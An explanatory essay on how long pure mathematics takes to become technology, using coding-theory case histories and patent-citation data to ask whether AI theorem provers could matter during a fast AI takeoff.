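# How long pure mathematics takes to become technology, and what that implies for automated research

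## What is being timed, and why it matters for AI

Pure mathematics is mathematics that people pursue for its own sake, with no application in view. The label describes their intention rather than the subject, so pure mathematics can later become technology, meaning a method, device or program that people rely on outside mathematics. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, points out that most theorems have no direct practical application. But the exceptions include the number theory behind internet encryption and the algebra that lets a scratched disc play, and some of them were a century or more old before anybody needed them.

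The lag is the number of years between the publication of a mathematical result and its first practical use. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now prove theorems in large numbers, and some forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers within a few years. If a theorem needs decades to become useful, the theorems AI is proving now may be put to use too late to affect that transition.

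### Choosing the two dates

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can still add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The smallest has just 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Évariste Galois described these systems in 1830, and E. H. Moore completed their classification in 1893. In 1938 the statistician R. C. Bose used them to construct layouts for experiments. In 1960 Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon built an error-correcting code from them, which adds extra symbols to a message so that a receiver can repair damage, and compact disc players with a version of that code went on sale in 1982. The lag in years then depends on which pair of dates one picks:

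| Start of the clock | Experiment layouts (1938) | Reed–Solomon code (1960) | Compact disc (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galois (1830) | 108 | 130 | 152 |
| Moore (1893) | 45 | 67 | 89 |

The figure that best fits the definition above is 108 years, if a statistician's layouts count as a practical use. The same history can also yield 152 years for someone who wants a dramatic number, or 45 for someone who wants a modest one.

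The delay can also be measured from when the need arises. Claude Shannon founded the mathematical theory of reliable communication over noisy channels in 1948, and Reed and Solomon published twelve years later. For most of the preceding century, nobody had digital messages to protect, so no amount of cleverness would have put the mathematics to use sooner. This matters for AI because people there already have the problem and are looking hard for anything that helps.

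Engineers sometimes use a mathematical method before anyone has proved that it works. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a faster variant of gradient descent, the step-by-step downhill search that trains neural networks. Machine-learning engineers used versions of his method for years before anyone could prove that it always settles at the lowest point rather than circling it forever. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ernest Ryu of UCLA worked with ChatGPT and found a proof within days in October 2025, when the method was 42 years old. In such cases, finding a proof faster gives engineers reassurance sooner but doesn't speed up the technology, which is already in use.

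A lag can be measured only for results that have already been used. The data therefore exclude a theorem from 2020 that will first be used in 2090, as well as any theorem that will never be used.

### The four stages

Between an open question and a common tool lie four stages: proof, matching, engineering and adoption.

Proof means establishing the result, and users do not always wait for it. Mathematicians have assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true, and have written hundreds of papers on what would follow. Anyone willing to risk its being false could have built on it without waiting for a proof.

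Matching happens when someone with a problem finds that a result applies to it. That person must either know the result or be able to recognise it in another field's vocabulary. For finite fields and digital messages, matching took most of the 130 years.

Engineering makes the thing work. Reed and Solomon's own decoding procedure was too slow to be much use, and Elwyn Berlekamp didn't find a fast one until the late 1960s. Adoption is the spread to wide use, which depends on standards, prices, replacement cycles and habit.

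In the strict sense, the lag runs from the publication of a proof to the first working use, so it excludes the work of proving and most of adoption. An AI system that only proved theorems would therefore produce them sooner without shortening the lag that follows. Shortening the lag requires faster matching or engineering.

### What AI provers could do by December 2026

An AI prover is an AI system that finds proofs or disproofs of mathematical statements, in ordinary prose or in a proof-checking language. In the summer of 2025 the best provers solved five out of six problems in a contest for school students. On October 6, 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers that answer 377 open questions from nearly every branch of mathematics, all written by one unreleased model. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports the company's estimate that the average result took about as much computing as three hours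 of ChatGPT Pro. A month before the release, OpenAI had spent millions of dollars of computing on a single problem about fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the proof came at the end of the craziest six months in the history of mathematics. Two weeks later an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Still, the October model failed on the vast majority of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, and Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, judged in September that AI arguably lagged at building theories and asking questions.

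Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that its appeal lies largely in its library, Mathlib, a big stock of verified mathematics on which new proofs can build. Lean lets people trust an AI's proof without relying on a human reader. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code, more than any referee could read. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it, several independent checking programs had accepted it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean guarantees only the statement written in the code. The Lean theorem on the four-dimensional sphere establishes that the conjecture is false, but it leaves out companion results, including the existence of infinitely many counterexamples, which GeekRadar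 lists in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). OpenAI also gave a second argument for the main result, using tools that Kim Morrison helped to invent. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, has started a project to put that argument into Lean too.

### How long takeoff might last

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide audience, considered takeoffs lasting from minutes to centuries. Forecasters now mostly talk about months or years.

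In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes a single year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By November the group again expected faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65%. One of the simple models they consult,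 by Tom Davidson, puts the time to superintelligence at about a year, provided that improvements in AI software can lead to further improvements without new hardware.

*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay written after the 2025 Olympiad results, describes a slower scenario in which AI spends several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, vastly better than people at mathematics but still worse at most office jobs. The essay sets aside the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. The fast forecasts depend on that speedup, so the two camps are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects further forecast revisions from November, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's move to superintelligence by 2030, as well as the views of many sceptics.

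A theorem published in December 2026 can be useful at any time until takeoff ends, so the relevant period includes any time before takeoff begins as well as takeoff itself. That period lasts one to three years on the fast forecasts, about four on Patel's, and into the 2030s on the slower ones. All of these are much shorter than the 108 years finite fields took to become technology.

### The argument, and where it can break

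The argument under test is brief:

1. New pure mathematics takes decades to come into practical use.
2. Takeoff will be over within a few years.
3. Therefore AI provers cannot affect takeoff.

The argument has force. You can accept it without predicting which theorems AI will prove or doubting that the proofs are correct. But its conclusion depends on some assumptions that the short version leaves out.

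One assumption is that every result takes decades to find a use. The average delay can be long even if people put a few results to use within months, and a prover that produces thousands of theorems may produce some of those. If, purely for illustration, one theorem in a thousand found a use within two years, a hundred thousand new theorems would yield a hundred such uses. These might all be in fields other than AI, such as optics or timetabling, in which case the argument could survive in a weaker form.

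The lag may not stay as long as it has been. Every historical figure for it comes from a time when people did the matching and the engineering, and AI may shorten those stages as well as proof. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT is very good at finding literature and connections that an ordinary academic search misses, which is a large part of matching. Cheap proofs might also change what people bother to formalise. In a reply to *Superhuman math AI*, one reader suggested that some industries build and test prototypes only because hiring a mathematician and waiting ten years costs more, and that they would switch if an answer cost little and came the same day, though the reader could not name such an industry. *Superhuman math AI* itself predicts a smaller effect, because formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences.

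The argument also assumes that a prover matters only through the theorems it proves. It could matter in three ways, and the lag affects them very differently.

On the product route, an AI prover matters because somebody uses the theorems it proves. Useful results could include a faster algorithm for training neural networks or a theorem that helps with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The argument from lags is an objection to this route. The essay's author, who works on alignment theory, thinks the more mathematical parts of that field would speed up significantly, though philosophical obstacles that no proof can remove might remain.

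On the skill route, the theorems could go unread and the prover would still matter, because the abilities or training methods behind it carry over to coding and research. Proofs suit AI training because a computer can grade them easily, and some software tasks share that property. Another reader of the essay argued that developers might reach superhuman mathematics by finding reliable ways to check arguments in prose. If so, the same methods should also improve performance on those software tasks, and AI research depends on software. The essay's author doubts that the mathematical ability itself would transfer as well, since at the highest level it may rest on specialist intuitions, and specialised mathematical talent transfers only modestly in humans. Williams thinks the Riemann proof might foreshadow faster AI progress or might come from a kind of intelligence that doesn't extend far beyond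 mathematics and code. Either way, the relevant delay is the time it takes to train and deploy the next model, and the history of finite fields has no bearing on that.

On the checking route, an AI prover matters because it makes guarantees about software, hardware or AI systems easy to prove. Proving mathematically that a program or device meets a written specification is called formal verification. Matching comes before proof here, the reverse of the usual order, because somebody already has a program and a worry about it. The theorem, for example that this program never leaks a particular key, is useful as soon as it is proved, even if it doesn't interest mathematicians.

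Once Lean checks the proof, the difficulty moves to writing down the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a blog about Lean, gives the example of a few lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The code compiles, but the statement is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert spots that at a glance. Of the 290 or so OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Mathematicians can compare the code with the main theorem, but developers who wanted a proof that an AI system pursues what its users intend would first have to write that intention down as a specification.

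## What the case histories show

Most of what people believe about the lag comes from stories. The best-known collection is *The unplanned impact of mathematics*, seven short histories that Rowlett gathered for *Nature* in 2011. In one, a number system from 1843 is used to rotate characters in computer games. In another, Einstein uses Bernhard Riemann's 1854 geometry of curved spaces to formulate general relativity in 1915. Rowlett concludes that nobody can guarantee in advance which pure mathematics will find a use, so mathematicians should follow their curiosity and wait. He was responding to British and American funding bodies, which wanted researchers to predict the impact of work they had not yet done.

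Rowlett wrote on The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, that mathematicians all seemed to believe in unplanned usefulness but kept offering the same three examples: number theory in cryptography, logic in computing and complex numbers in fluid mechanics. To build the collection, Rowlett asked members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for more.

Several of the seven case histories don't start from pure mathematics. Joseph Fourier developed the general theory of his series while working on heat. Probability theory began with gamblers who wanted to know their odds. William Rowan Hamilton spent the rest of his life promoting quaternions, the number system he invented in 1843, for use in mechanics and optics. The cases that clearly began as pure mathematics are Riemann's geometry, most of topology (the study of shape without distance) and the packing of spheres in eight dimensions.

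### Twelve cases with dates

The lags below run from publication to first practical use, and the last column records whether the inventors had a practical use in mind.

| Result | Published | First practical use | Wide use | Lag (years) | Use in view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite fields | 1830 | Experiment layouts, 1938 | Compact discs, 1982 | 108 | No |
| Quaternions (four-part numbers that describe rotations) | 1844 | Flight simulation, 1958 | Computer graphics, after 1985 | 114 | Partly |
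| Boole's algebra of true and false | 1847 | Relay circuits, 1938 | Digital computers, 1950s | 91 | No |
| Riemann's geometry of curved spaces | 1868 | Satellite clocks, 1977 | Satellite positioning, 1995 | 109 | No |
| E8, a dense packing of spheres in eight dimensions | 1873 | A modem, 1970s | None | about 100 | No |
| Radon's transform (recovers an object from its sums along lines) | 1917 | CT scan of a patient, 1971 | Hospitals, late 1970s | 54 | No |
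| Reed–Solomon codes | 1960 | Voyager probes, 1977 | Compact discs, 1982 | 17 | Yes |
| Gallager's parity-check codes | 1962 | Satellite television standard, 2003 | Phones, by 2010 | 41 | Yes |
| Viterbi's decoding algorithm | 1967 | Prototype decoder, about 1970 | Space and satellite links, late 1970s | about 3 | No |
| Algebraic-geometry codes | 1977 | None by 2006 | None | at least 29 | Yes |
| Compressed sensing (rebuilds an image from few measurements) | 2006 | Experimental MRI scans, 2007 | Commercial scanners, from 2017 | 1 | Yes |
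| Polar codes | 2009 | 5G phone networks, 2019 | 2020s | 10 | Yes |

Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Rowlett's contributors write that Hamilton's hopes for quaternions came true after 150 years, in gaming. But A. C. Robinson used quaternions to simulate aircraft motion in a 1958 report for the US Air Force, which shortens the lag to 114 years.

Riemann's case is even weaker. He gave his lecture in 1854, it appeared in print in 1868, and the first technology that depends on general relativity, which uses his geometry, is satellite positioning. A clock in a positioning satellite gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, and engineers have to correct for it. They could have done this without Riemann's geometry, because the part of the correction that comes from gravity follows from an argument Einstein published in 1907, five years before he took up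 that geometry.

The six older results took between 54 and 114 years. Of the five newer ones that found a use, four took 17 years or less. The table would probably show this pattern even if lags were not shrinking, because a result from 2000 can appear in a list made in 2026 only if its lag was 26 years or less. For example, if every lag were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 150 years, and this had not changed since 1850, the listed results from 1850 would have an average lag of 75 years and those from 2000 an average of 13. The slower results from 2000 would be missing because they had not found a use yet.

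The newer results also come mostly from people with an engineering problem to solve, so the table can't separate the effect of date from the effect of purpose. Viterbi's algorithm is an exception. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, a history of error-correcting codes by two engineers in the field, recount that Andrew Viterbi devised it in 1967 to prove bounds on error rates. Jerry Heller of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory realised that it could work in practice, and soon after 1969 the company Linkabit had a prototype that filled a rack. One case can't prove much, but Viterbi's readers had a product in mind even though he didn't, which suggests that how soon a theorem becomes technology depends more on how close it is to people with a problem it can solve than on what its inventor intended.

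### Finite fields and the compact disc

*The Mathematical Writings* (Neumann, 2015) dates the publication of Galois's article to June 1830, and *Linear groups in Galois fields* (2012), a study of how the idea spread, reports that textbooks covered the subject by 1866. Moore's later classification matters to algebraists, but an engineer who wants to protect bytes needs only the field with 256 elements, which Galois's construction supplies, so the delay was not due to a missing theorem.

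The delay was mostly due to a lack of demand. Once the need existed, people who knew the algebra soon began working on it. Within twelve years of Shannon's theory, three independent papers had described codes built from finite fields. One was by Reed and Solomon, and another was by D. K. Ray-Chaudhuri and the same Bose who had designed the experiment layouts.

In a Reed-Solomon code, the sender treats a message of m bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial and transmits the polynomial's value at every element of the field. Any m correct values determine the polynomial, so the receiver can use the extra values to identify a few wrong ones. Cipra (1993) calculates in *The Ubiquitous Reed-Solomon Codes* that a message of up to 251 bytes, sent as 256 values, can be recovered despite any two errors. Sending everything five times would give the same protection but take 1,255 bytes. Working in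 bytes also helps against scratches, because six damaged bits in a row spoil at most two bytes.

Making the code practical then took faster decoding and faster hardware. W. Wesley Peterson had a decoding method by 1960, but the work it required grew as the cube of d, the smallest number of places in which two valid messages differ. Berlekamp's 1968 method required work that grew only as about d². The code on the Voyager probes had d = 33, so Berlekamp's method cut the work by a factor of roughly thirty, ignoring constant factors. Robert McEliece, a coding theorist at Caltech, told Cipra that fast digital electronics did not exist in 1960 and that the code probably wasn't practical then.

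Even specialists found it hard to foresee how much hardware would improve. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, one coding theorist gave a talk that the field remembers as "coding is dead". Irwin Jacobs, a co-founder of Linkabit, stood up in the back row, held up an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney estimate that by 2006 the technology was about a million times faster than in 1971.

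Adoption depended on money and rival products. Immink, who worked on the compact disc at Philips, recalls that Sony and Philips each brought a code and tested them on scratched and dusty discs. In May 1980 they chose Sony's Reed–Solomon design because it handled damage far better. The design needed a decoder of at least half a million logic gates and a memory chip that cost about $50, which added noticeably to the price of a player.

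A machine that could prove any theorem on request would have saved very little of the 152 years that Galois's mathematics took to reach the shops. The first 118 years, up to Shannon, were spent waiting for demand, and matching the mathematics to that demand took another 12. Developing faster decoding and faster chips took the next 17, up to Voyager, and turning a space technology into a consumer product took the last 5.

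### Gallager's codes, shelved and revived

Shannon had proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate, now called the Shannon limit, below which one can send data with almost no errors. He also proved that long codes chosen at random come close to it. But nobody could decode them. A receiver working by brute force would have to compare the incoming signal with every possible message, and there are about 10³⁰¹ possible messages of just 1,000 bits.

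Robert Gallager, a student at MIT, devised low-density parity-check codes in his 1960 thesis. The work was never pure mathematics. *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1962) acknowledges money from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, and sets out to avoid "excessive equipment or computation". A parity check requires a given group of bits to contain an even number of 1s. In Gallager's codes, each check covers only a few bits and each bit belongs to only a few checks. His small example has 20 bits and 15 checks, with three checks on every bit. If noise flips only the first bit, all three of its checks fail, while every other bit has at most one failing check. The decoder therefore flips the first bit back and checks again. A better version keeps a probability for each bit and repeatedly updates it from the probabilities of the bits that share its checks. The computation per bit in each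 round does not grow with the length of the code.

The design was still too demanding for the hardware of the day. In 1962 entrepreneurs founded a company, Codex, around codes by Gallager and James Massey. It sold hundreds of decoders during the 1960s but never seriously considered building one for this design. Gallager told MIT News in 2010 that he had had "a little bit of an inkling" of how good his codes were, but also suspected they might not be good.

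Hardware limits no longer explain the neglect by the 1980s, and Costello and Forney find it hard to explain. In 1981 Michael Tanner published a generalisation of Gallager's idea and pointed out that its decoders would suit large chips working in parallel. The field largely forgot that paper too. In *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, MacKay and Neal (1996) report Gallager's guess that people may have assumed a rival design, which chains two codes together, was better in practice.

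Then in 1993 Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux, who came from electronics, presented "turbo codes" that ran close to the Shannon limit. Many listeners assumed they had miscalculated the signal power by a factor of two. Other laboratories confirmed the result within a year, and people began looking for similar schemes. David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, and Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist in Toronto, generalised one of their own designs and then found they had reinvented Gallager's codes and his decoder. They remarked of such codes that "we could think of them, and decode them, thirty-five years ago". Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at MIT, reached similar codes independently.

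Progress after that was fairly quick. Researchers found that the codes improve if some bits belong to many more checks than others, and a simulated code of this kind came within 0.04 decibels of the limit, a difference in power of about 1%. A start-up, Digital Fountain, sold a variant for internet downloads. The codes became part of a satellite television standard in 2003, and by 2010 commercial phones contained chips for decoding them.

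Roughly 18 of the 41 years went to hardware, 15 to neglect and 8 to engineering and standards. An AI with a good memory for old papers would not have been enough to prevent the neglect, because some people already knew both the theory and the engineering. Forney worked at Codex from the 1960s and knew Gallager's codes well, but he and his colleagues had no reason to look again at something the field had tried and dismissed until turbo codes gave them one. An AI that merely found Gallager's paper in 1985 would also have found the general opinion that the codes were impractical, so somebody would still have had to rerun the experiment to save the 15 years.

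### Polar codes and compressed sensing

Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Ankara published polar codes in 2009. They were the first codes with an explicit construction and a fast decoder that provably reach the Shannon limit on a broad class of channels. Arıkan's construction combines two copies of a noisy channel so that one gets worse and the other gets better. If the original channel loses each bit with probability ε, the two new ones lose a bit with probabilities 2ε − ε² and ε². Starting from ε = ½, that gives ¾ and ¼, and another round gives 15/16, 9/16, 7/16 and 1/16. The average is still ½, but after many rounds nearly every channel is either almost useless or almost perfect. The sender puts the data on the good ones and fixed, known bits on the bad ones.

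Here the theorem, the demand, the chips and the people were all in place from the start. But at the code lengths phones use, polar codes with their original decoder did worse than existing codes. In 2011 Ido Tal and Alexander Vardy fixed this with a decoder that keeps a list of likely messages instead of just one. The rest of the delay was largely due to the timing of new mobile networks. A new generation arrives about once a decade, and the first 4G networks opened in 2009, the year of Arıkan's paper. In November 2016 the standards body for mobile phones chose polar codes for 5G's control signals and a version of Gallager's codes for its data. The first commercial 5G networks opened in 2019.

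Compressed sensing went from theorem to first use even faster. An MRI scanner measures the strength of one wave pattern after another and adds the patterns up into an image, so the length of the scan depends on how many patterns it measures. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, showed in papers published in 2006 that a random selection of the measurements can be enough. This works if the image is sparse, meaning that a suitable description of it is mostly zeros. Among all the images that fit the data, the computer picks the one whose description has the smallest sum of absolute values.

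Michael Lustig, Donoho and John Pauly published MRI scans made this way in 2007. Manufacturers got US clearance to sell the method in their scanners ten years later. In BBVA OpenMind's *Wave Theory and Compressed Sensing* (2020), Tao said the method matters especially for children, who sometimes needed an anaesthetic to lie still through a long scan. The first lag, from theorem to scan, was short because Donoho, who had proved some of the theorems, was working with people who built scanners.

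AI developers resemble the phone makers of 2009 much more than Galois's contemporaries, because they already have a problem to solve, the computers to work on it and plenty of staff who read mathematics. The relevant lags are therefore those that begin once a need exists. In the table these range from 1 to 17 years, though Gallager's 41 years is a warning that the wait can be much longer. The lower end of the range fits within even a fast takeoff. Developers could also skip some slow steps, since changing how they train a model needs no international standard and, in most places, no regulator's approval.

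### The failures that nobody writes up

A week or so after Rowlett's collection appeared, Scientific American's *When Math(s) Turns Out To Be Useful* objected that picking out successes can't show whether most mathematics ever finds an application. That would require tracking every theorem from, say, 1900, which no collection of stories does.

Coding theory gives a partial check, because Costello and Forney describe the disappointments as well as the triumphs. It is a favourable sample, since most of the field's results were meant for use. Algebraic-geometry codes are perhaps its deepest mathematics, and for long messages over large enough alphabets they beat the best bound previously known. Nobody had adopted them by 2006. In *Good Error-Correcting Codes Based on Very Sparse Matrices*, MacKay (1999) had already judged that they did not seem destined for practical use, because decoding them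 took too much computation. Bose and Ray-Chaudhuri's codes, which came from the same burst of work as Reed and Solomon's, have seen little use except for detecting errors. Sequential decoding was used on a space probe in 1968 but then lost out to Viterbi's algorithm, which was the better choice by the time electronics could support sequential decoding widely.

Mathematics that finds a use doesn't always stay in use, and this is true even of E8, one of the main examples in Rowlett's collection. Gordon Lang built a modem around E8 in the 1970s. But the first international modem standard with an error-correcting code, in 1986, used a different family of codes, and so did its successor, because those codes performed better for the same amount of computation.

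Halfspace's *What math is waiting for the world to catch up to?* (2021) is an essay by a programmer who was disappointed to find that more than half of the theoretical topics that had once seemed useful were not usable. One example is list decoding, in which the receiver accepts a short list of candidate messages and can therefore cope with more errors. In 2006 Costello and Forney hoped that the algebraic version for Reed–Solomon codes would find a use, but fifteen years later the programmer could find none outside theory. Radio amateurs had in fact been using one such decoder since the mid-2000s to pick up faint signals bounced off the moon, which shows that it is also hard to establish that a piece of mathematics is unused.

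The same essay suggests that it is historically unusual for the mathematics to come first. For most of history, people built things that worked and mathematicians explained them afterwards, as with calculus, which scientists used for well over a century before it had rigorous foundations. If that is right, collections like Rowlett's describe unusual cases.

These biases have different effects. Leaving out failures makes mathematics look more useful than it is, while asking for surprising stories favours long lags, because people are rarely surprised when an engineer uses a recent theorem. Averaging the table therefore can't give a typical lag, and the lag of about a century suggested by its older rows mainly reflects which stories people like to tell.

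### Would somebody have reinvented it?

Another objection goes deeper. Perhaps the old theorem wasn't needed, because whoever had the problem would have worked it out anyway.

Radon's transform is the best example of mathematics that came before a technology but played no part in its invention. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body along many lines and measures the total density along each one. Johann Radon showed in 1917 how to reconstruct the inside of an object from such totals. Allan Cormack, a physicist, solved the problem independently and published his solution in 1963 and 1964. He said in his Nobel lecture that he learned of Radon's work only about 14 years after he had started. Godfrey Hounsfield, the engineer who built the first scanner at EMI, used a computer to find the image by successive approximation. The first scan of a patient, in 1971, would probably have happened on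 the same day without Radon's paper.

Claude Shannon learned Boole's algebra as a student and applied it to relay circuits in work he published in 1938. Akira Nakashima, an engineer at NEC in Japan, had begun publishing an algebra of relay circuits a few years earlier, and only afterwards recognised it as Boole's. Gallager's error-correcting codes were also reinvented, as MacKay and Neal acknowledge.

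Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews evidence on how often researchers find the same result independently. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, including mathematicians, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of this happening over a whole project is about 2.5%. In structural biology, where a central database records nearly every finished protein structure, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If somebody else has a probability p of finding a given idea each year, the chance that it is still missing after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p between 2% and 3%, an ordinary result that its discoverer had not found would have a 54% to 67% chance of still being missing after 20 years.

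Ideas that look important beforehand attract more people. If each idea had a 10% chance of being found each year, a figure Clancy uses as an illustration and not a measurement, half would be found within seven years and only 12% would still be missing after 20. Clancy concludes that the fragile ideas are those whose importance shows only in retrospect. Pure mathematics that later becomes technology fits this description until the need arises. Then people can see that the idea matters, and some, like Cormack and Nakashima, go looking for it. On this reckoning, an old theorem saves its eventual user some years of work, which is useful but much less than the century between the theorem and its use.

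The objection has its own selection problem, because people remember the engineers who reinvented something but not the ones who got stuck and gave up. One example of getting stuck comes from the Cold War, which kept American and Soviet mathematicians partly apart for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard badly wanted the answer to a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and he had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he found that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems, which he and his first-rate colleagues had not reinvented.

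A ready-made theory can also suggest the application. In the 1960s Lang, the modem designer, was collecting all the mathematics he could find. Once he pictured each signal as a point surrounded by a ball of noise, he saw that fitting in more signals meant packing the balls more tightly, and the geometer Donald Coxeter could tell him about the packings in eight dimensions. Einstein knew in 1912 what he wanted to say about gravity but not how to write it down. His friend Marcel Grossmann helped him use methods that Italian geometers had been developing since 1892, and by 1915 he had his theory. He would probably have taken longer if he had also had to invent the geometry.

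Shannon's theorem is a stronger example. Before 1948, engineers generally assumed that they could make errors ever rarer only by sending data ever more slowly. Shannon proved that this was unnecessary at rates below a channel's capacity, but he didn't show how to build a practical code. Knowing that good codes existed gave people a reason to look for practical ones, and Gallager, Berrou and Arıkan all spent years looking.

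If an AI prover can reinvent a theorem in an afternoon of computing, there is less reason to stockpile theorems, because a developer can request one when the need comes up. The prover's speed on demand then matters more than how many theorems it has already proved. But a developer can only request a theorem that somebody has thought to state. Cormack could have requested Radon's theorem because he knew exactly what he wanted, but no telephone engineer in 1940 would have known to ask for Shannon's.

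## What citations between patents and papers show

A collection of stories leaves out the theorems that nobody used. Researchers can count those too by using citation databases, which list every paper in the journals they cover. A US patent has to cite earlier work that bears on whether the invention is new, sometimes including scientific papers, so researchers can also measure the years between a paper and the patents that cite it.

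The most informative study for mathematics is *The Dual Frontier* (2017) by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University. They linked 4.8 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 with 32 million papers from 1945 to 2013. Patents rarely cite pure mathematics directly, so Ahmadpoor and Jones also followed chains of citations from a patent to an engineering paper, then to a more theoretical paper, and so on back to a theorem.

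A paper's citation distance, D, is the fewest citation steps linking it to a patent. A paper that a patent cites directly has D = 1. Any other paper's D is one more than the lowest D among the papers that cite it. If no chain of citations links a paper to a patent, the paper has no distance and counts as unconnected. Patents also have a distance. A patent that cites a paper has D = 1, and the D of a patent that cites only other patents is one more than the lowest D among the patents it cites.

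### A small example

Here is an invented network of five papers and two patents.

| Document | Year | Cited by | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper P | 2004 | Patent X | 1 |
| Paper Q | 1995 | Paper P | 2 |
| Paper R | 1985 | Papers P and Q | 2 |
| Paper S | 1980 | Papers Q and T | 3 |
| Paper T | 2001 | Nobody | None |
| Patent X | 2010 | Patent Y | 1 |
| Patent Y | 2015 | Nobody | 2 |

Patent X cites paper P, so both have D = 1. P cites Q, so Q is at 2. Both P and Q cite R, and the route through P is shorter, so R is also at 2. Q cites S, so S is at 3. T cites S, but no paper or patent cites T, so T is unconnected. Patent Y cites only patent X, so Y is at 2.

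The four connected papers have a mean D of 2. They make up 80% of all the papers but 100% of the cited ones, so such a percentage means little unless we know which papers it counts.

Distance and delay can also move in opposite directions. S came out 30 years before patent X. If patent Y had cited S as well, the distance of S would have dropped from 3 to 1, but the delay would have grown to 35 years because it would be measured to Y, which dates from 2015.

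### How far mathematics is from a patent

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that 80% of papers with at least one citation lead to a patent, and that 61% of patents lead back to a paper. Jones had not expected the first figure to be so high, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017).

Of 185 fields, mathematics was the farthest from patents. Its connected papers had a mean D of 4.97 in the article and 4.92 in a supplementary table, so about four other papers typically separated each from the nearest patent.

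Papers that a patent cited directly came out 6.66 years before it on average, and papers at D = 6 came out about 20 to 23 years before. The last column below gives the delay at each field's mean distance, calculated from a straight line between those two delays.

| Field | Mean D | Papers connected to a patent | Delay implied by D (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.97 | 38% | 17–20 |
| Applied mathematics | 3.77 | 45% | 14–16 |
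| Statistics | 3.43 | 57% | 13–15 |
| Computer science theory | 2.49 | 46% | 11–12 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.24 | 54% | 10–11 |

The implied delays are rough estimates, because the line comes from averages over all fields and mathematics may well be slower than most. *Time Dilation in Mathematical Citations*, a playful pilot study of the ages of works researchers cite, jokes that a lemma can be "recent" after 12 years.

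The percentages are probably lower than the overall figure of 80% because they include papers that nobody has ever cited. Papers on artificial intelligence are unusually close to patents, so far more than 54% of them would probably be connected if only cited papers counted. If uncited papers are included, 62% of all mathematical papers had led to no patent by 2015, even through a long chain of citations.

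A new result in theoretical computer science starts about half as far from a patent as a typical result in mathematics, but its implied delay of 11 or 12 years is still several times longer than a fast takeoff.

AI might affect some parts of the delay differently from others. Each extra step between papers adds roughly three years, during which researchers develop the idea, and AI systems that do research could shorten those steps a lot. The last step, from a paper to a patent, takes another 6.66 years. If AI made every step between papers instantaneous and changed nothing else, a mathematical result would still take more than six years to reach a patent.

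### Why these delays are so much shorter than a century

Jones told Kellogg Insight that discoveries produce benefits in "a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years". The older case histories had lags of 54 to 114 years, so the two kinds of evidence seem to conflict.

Part of the explanation is that the oldest papers in the data date from 1945 and the newest patents from 2015, so no delay can be longer than 70 years. Galois, Boole, Riemann and Radon all published too early to be included. As in the table of case histories, newer results can show only short delays, and recent papers make up a large part of the data because researchers publish far more than they used to.

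The late start of the patent data causes an error in the other direction. Viterbi's 1967 algorithm was in a prototype by about 1970, but the data doesn't include patents from that year, so the shortest delay that could be measured for his paper is about nine years.

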